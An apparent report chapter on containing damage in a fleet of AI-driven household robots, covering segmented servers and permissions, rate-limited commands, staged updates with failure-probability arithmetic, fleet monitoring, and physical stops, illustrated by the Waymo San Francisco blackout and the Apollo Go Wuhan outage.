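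Still, some closed products get no outside examination, even when a government has to decide whether they are dangerous. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026) notes that a foreign inverter maker seeking a US exemption has no way to submit a code audit or show that nobody can manipulate its device remotely. Public audits could also help settle disputes over evidence. In 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented radios in some Chinese inverters, but it couldn't determine how many devices they had examined. Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". Published test results with model numbers would have let other engineers check the experts' findings.

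Escrow protects owners against a maker's collapse. The maker deposits its source code, build instructions and server software with an independent company, which releases them if the maker goes bankrupt or ends support. The deposit has to stay current, and someone has to test that the code produces working software. The key used to sign updates needs different treatment, because if the escrow company published it, anyone who could reach the robots could send them malicious updates that they would accept.

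It would be safer to deposit a final update that the maker has already signed. This update would let an owner replace the maker's key with a new service provider's key by pressing a button inside the robot. A thief who stole the update early would still have to visit each robot. If an owner did nothing, the robot would accept no further updates and should then disconnect from the internet.

Escrow doesn't pay anyone to run the servers afterwards, so for simple products a smaller step may be more useful, such as publishing the instructions that other programs need to control the device. Bose did this when it ended cloud support for its SoundTouch speakers in 2026, and owners could keep using them at home.

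Protected research access deals with the loss of outside help. The maker provides a test server with invented customers and promises not to sue anyone who follows its rules. It also sets a date after which researchers may publish their findings, even if it has not fixed the flaw. Drinor found the flaw in Apple's cloud software in a test environment like this, without touching anybody's data. Access should be open to anyone who accepts the rules, because a maker that picks the researchers may well leave out amateurs like Azdoufal.

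## Containing the damage when a protection fails

Outside researchers won't find every flaw before an attacker does, so a maker also has to limit what an attacker can do after a break-in. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs asked how to limit an AI system's "blast radius" when something goes wrong. For a fleet, this means assuming that somebody will eventually take over a server, corrupt the model or hijack some of the robots, and designing everything else to keep the harm small.

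The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, recommends four of these five measures: separate networks, narrow permissions, monitoring across the fleet and physical stops that work without the AI. It doesn't discuss the fifth, releasing updates in stages, and it gives no evidence of how much harm the other four prevent. The case for all five therefore rests on how they work, some arithmetic and what happened when real fleets failed.

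### Dividing the fleet and its permissions

The Canadian Centre advises operators to separate the networks that run AI from those that control physical equipment, and to allow only a few kinds of message between them. In a household robot, the boundary can be between the main processor, which runs the model and connects to the internet, and the small controllers that drive the motors. The controllers might accept a target position and a speed, but refuse any message that would raise their limits. Somebody who takes over the main processor can still move the arm, but can't swing it at full power.

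The maker can divide its servers too. If it splits the 100,000 robots into 20 groups of 5,000, each with its own command server, database and passwords, an intruder who breaks into one group reaches only 5% of the fleet. The certificate from a single Shark vacuum gave access to so many others because no such division existed within a region. But the division would not contain an intruder who had an administrator's password for all 20 groups, or who exploited a flaw in the software that all 20 servers run.

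Permissions limit what an intruder can do inside a group. The Canadian Centre wants each automated service to have its own identity, credentials that expire quickly and access only to what it needs. A program that counts dropped cups needs fault codes but no video. A download server needs to pass on signed files but never needs to sign them. A remote expert needs access to one robot for perhaps half an hour, after the owner agrees. If 50 experts are working at once, a thief who steals all their sessions can control 50 robots.

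Some services need to reach every robot, but the maker can limit how quickly they do so. Suppose a separate computer has to approve each command that comes from the company instead of an owner, and it approves commands to at most 10 robots a minute. An intruder on the command server would need almost a week to reach all 100,000 robots. The limit has to be on a separate computer because the intruder could remove it if it were on the command server.

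### Sending an update to 1,000 robots first

Thapa and colleagues list staged deployment among the defences that researchers propose against compromised suppliers, and say operators need a quick way to return to an earlier version. The maker sends an update to a small group, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault strikes each robot with probability p on any day, the chance that n robots all escape it for d days is

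(1 − p)^(n × d)

The table applies this to 1,000 robots for one day.

| Problem in the update | Chance that the test group shows nothing | Robots affected if the whole fleet has the update |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that strikes 2% of robots a day | About 1 in 600 million | 2,000 a day |
| A fault that strikes 1 robot in 10,000 a day | 90% | 10 a day |
| A backdoor whose trigger the attacker withholds | Practically 100% | None until the attacker uses the trigger, then possibly all |

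The maker needs about 30,000 robot-days of testing to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault, which could be 1,000 robots for a month or 10,000 for three days. More testing doesn't help against the backdoor. Malicious software can also contain a timer and do nothing until the test is over.

These figures assume that the maker recognises the fault, which is harder if robots also fail for other reasons. If 1% of robots need a restart on an ordinary day, a group of 1,000 will have about 10 restarts, give or take 3. A fault in 2% of robots raises that to about 30, which is easy to notice. A fault in 0.2% raises it to about 12, which is within the normal variation. The maker should therefore compare the test group with a similar group that still has the old version, and choose both groups at random. A test group made up of employees could miss some faults, since their homes may have few spiral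 staircases or deep carpets.

A test group is much less useful if the maker can't reverse the update. Each robot can keep the previous version in a second area of storage and return to it automatically if the new one fails to start. Returning to an old version conflicts with the version check that stops attackers from reinstalling old software, so the maker can wait until an update has passed every stage before telling robots to refuse the previous version. To reverse the update after that, the maker can sign the old model again under a new version number.

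### Security patches that can't wait

Releasing patches slowly protects the fleet from the maker's mistakes but leaves it exposed to known flaws for longer. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 robots, and criminals are hijacking 0.5% of the unpatched ones a day. The maker sends a patch to 1,000 robots on the first day, expands the group to 10,000 for the next two days, and then releases it to everyone. During those three days, the criminals hijack about 1,400 robots.

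Releasing the patch to everyone immediately would avoid nearly all the losses from a staged release. But if there is a 1% chance that the patch disables all 100,000 robots, the average loss is 1,000 robots. A maker that couldn't survive losing the whole fleet may reasonably choose the staged release, even though it loses more robots on average.

Shorter stages are usually a better compromise. With two stages of six hours each, the criminals hijack only about 240 robots. Six hours is long enough to catch a fault that appears at once, as CrowdStrike's did, but not one that takes days to develop. If nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, the maker can wait longer, but not indefinitely, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version and may learn of the flaw as soon as the first robots get the patch.

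The maker can sometimes avoid the choice. A fix on the maker's own server protects every robot immediately, and a small settings change could switch off Bluetooth setup for a few days while the full patch goes through its stages. Keeping security patches separate from new models also helps. If both arrive together and the new model makes robots drop cups, the maker can't remove it without reopening the security hole.

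### Watching the whole fleet

The Canadian Centre recommends recording the normal behaviour of each type of device and raising an alarm when a device departs from it. Warning signs include new outgoing connections, changed fingerprints of software or models, and sudden changes in how often the model runs or how confident its answers are. The Centre says smaller organisations can start with a few basic rules and quarantine devices automatically.

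Attack detection can work well on household devices. In *N-BaIoT* (2018), Yair Meidan and colleagues trained a small model for each of nine products, such as doorbells and security cameras, on that product's normal network traffic. They then infected the products with Mirai and a similar program. The models detected every attack and wrongly flagged only about 0.7% of the normal traffic samples.

That error rate would still be a problem for a large fleet. If each of the 100,000 robots had one such check a day, the maker would get about 700 false alarms. If criminals had hijacked 10 robots and the system detected all 10, only 1.4% of the alarms would be real. Automatic quarantine would disconnect about 700 households a day whose robots had not been hijacked.

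The total number of alarms is more informative. If false alarms are independent, the daily total normally varies by about 26, so 10 hijacked robots would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, but 300 would be obvious. Fleet monitoring can therefore reveal a mass attack but is poor at finding a single victim. Also, the attacks that Meidan and colleagues tested produce a lot of unusual traffic, while a robot that drops a kettle when it sees a logo might produce none.

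Thapa and colleagues argue that research focuses too much on detectors' accuracy. They say the useful measure in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, is the time from the start of an incident until someone has contained it. That includes the time people need to check the alarm, decide what to do and confirm that their response worked.

A failure of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco shows how long an operator can take to stop a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that these requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and that some cars waited at junctions for an answer. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., roughly 55 minutes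 later. If an intruder were sending commands to 10 more household robots each minute, the same delay would let the intruder reach about 550 robots.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops. Not every stop involved a dark traffic light, and the percentage counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Relatively few cars caused the damage. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

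Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power. Such an alert takes little work to add because it only has to count messages the company already receives.

A maker should be careful about what an alarm does automatically, because an attacker who learns the rules could make healthy robots look suspicious so that the maker disconnects them. A limit on automatic quarantines, such as 50 robots an hour without a person's approval, would contain that attack too. The robots also need to keep signed records of commands and alarms, so that after an intrusion the maker can identify the 550 robots it has to inspect.

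### Stops that don't depend on the model

Wherever AI controls physical equipment, the Canadian Centre asks operators to work out the worst thing that could happen and to provide a fallback that works without the AI, such as an emergency stop or a spring-closed valve. Operators should test these fallbacks regularly.

The maker of the household robot could fit a clutch that slips when the hand squeezes too hard, a simple separate circuit that slows any joint that moves too fast, and a red stop button on the robot's back. These work even if the model is wrong, poisoned or under an attacker's control. But the clutch and circuit limit only force and speed, so a robot that can lift a full kettle could still slowly pour it over somebody.

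The button also has to stop the robot safely. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machinery, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. Cutting the power immediately suits a saw, but it would make a 60-kilogram humanoid fall over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. The humanoid needs brakes in its joints or a separate controller that lowers it to a kneeling position before the power is cut.

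### When a hundred robotaxis stopped

A stop that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when a whole fleet stops at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reported that more than 100 cars stopped. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

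The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger told Chinese media that the emergency button kept cutting him off and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

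Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that it was running again in three districts.

The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. It names no official source. If it is right, each car followed a rule that makes sense for one faulty taxi in a quiet street, and an attacker could have caused the same harm by cutting the connection, without tampering with the model or any car.

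The commentary also describes a draft Chinese standard, completed in June, that would require a driving system to reach a reasonable outcome by itself when communication or remote help fails. This seems right, because a company employs only enough remote staff for ordinary days. If each of the 100,000 household robots needed six minutes of help once every ten days, and requests arrived evenly, 42 people on duty at all times could handle them. If a power cut then left 5,000 robots needing help at once, they would need about 12 hours to answer all the requests.

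Bringing the fleet back also takes planning. Stanford CIS noticed that some Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots "in waves".

An operator can often restrict the service instead of stopping it. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company withdrew freeway rides in every city that had them but kept its service on city streets. A week later, Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet before a storm, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay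 Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Its cars still blocked flooded streets and Waymo had to pause the service, but the smaller fleet presumably meant fewer stuck cars.

The table shows how the maker of the household robots could do the same.

| What may have failed | What the maker switches off | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Command server | Commands from the internet, including remote experts | Chores that somebody starts with a button on the robot |
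| New model | That model | Chores with the previous model |
| Update signing key | All updates | Simple chores, while the maker replaces the key |
| One robot's software | Its connections to the servers and to other robots | Nothing, until a repairer has inspected it |

If robots are injuring people and the maker can't tell which function is to blame, it should stop all the robots. Before stopping, each robot should put down anything it is holding and move off any stairs, provided the software that does this is still trustworthy. The maker also has to warn households where somebody relies on the robot for meals or medicine.

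### What to do first with little money

A small company can't do everything at once. The computer scientist Butler Lampson, quoted in the workshop record, wrote that practical security balances the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. By that standard, the maker of the 100,000 robots should begin with measures that are cheap now and very expensive to add later.

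Planning to contain the damage can start with an exercise from the Canadian guidance, which is to take one device and identify what it decides by itself, what inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails and what fallback exists. A few engineers could do this for the household robot in a day or two.

Physical limits, such as a clutch or a red stop button, come next because they still work when everything else has failed and can't be added over the network. Adding them to robots already in homes would take a visit to each one. Until then, the maker can use an ordinary update to lower the speed and force limits in the motor controllers, then block remote changes to those limits.

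After that, the maker should remove permissions that nobody needs, make the others expire and add the limit of 10 robots a minute. These changes mostly take engineers' time, and they reduce the harm from a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Staged releases take little more work. The maker has to choose the test groups, leave room on each robot for the previous version and accept that new features will arrive a few days later.

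Monitoring can start with a few counts, such as robots offline, company commands per minute, requests for help and models with an unknown fingerprint. The larger expense is having somebody available to respond. If an intruder takes over the command server on Saturday evening and nobody checks the alerts for 36 hours, the intruder can send commands to 21,600 robots even with the limit of 10 a minute. If somebody responds in 55 minutes, the intruder can reach only 550. A small company should therefore pay for an engineer on call before it buys more elaborate detection software.

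Dividing the servers into 20 groups can wait, since it would give the same few engineers many more systems to maintain and patch. The company could start with two groups, separating the video storage from the command server so that somebody who breaks into one doesn't automatically get access to the other. Running different models in one fleet should come last because of its cost.
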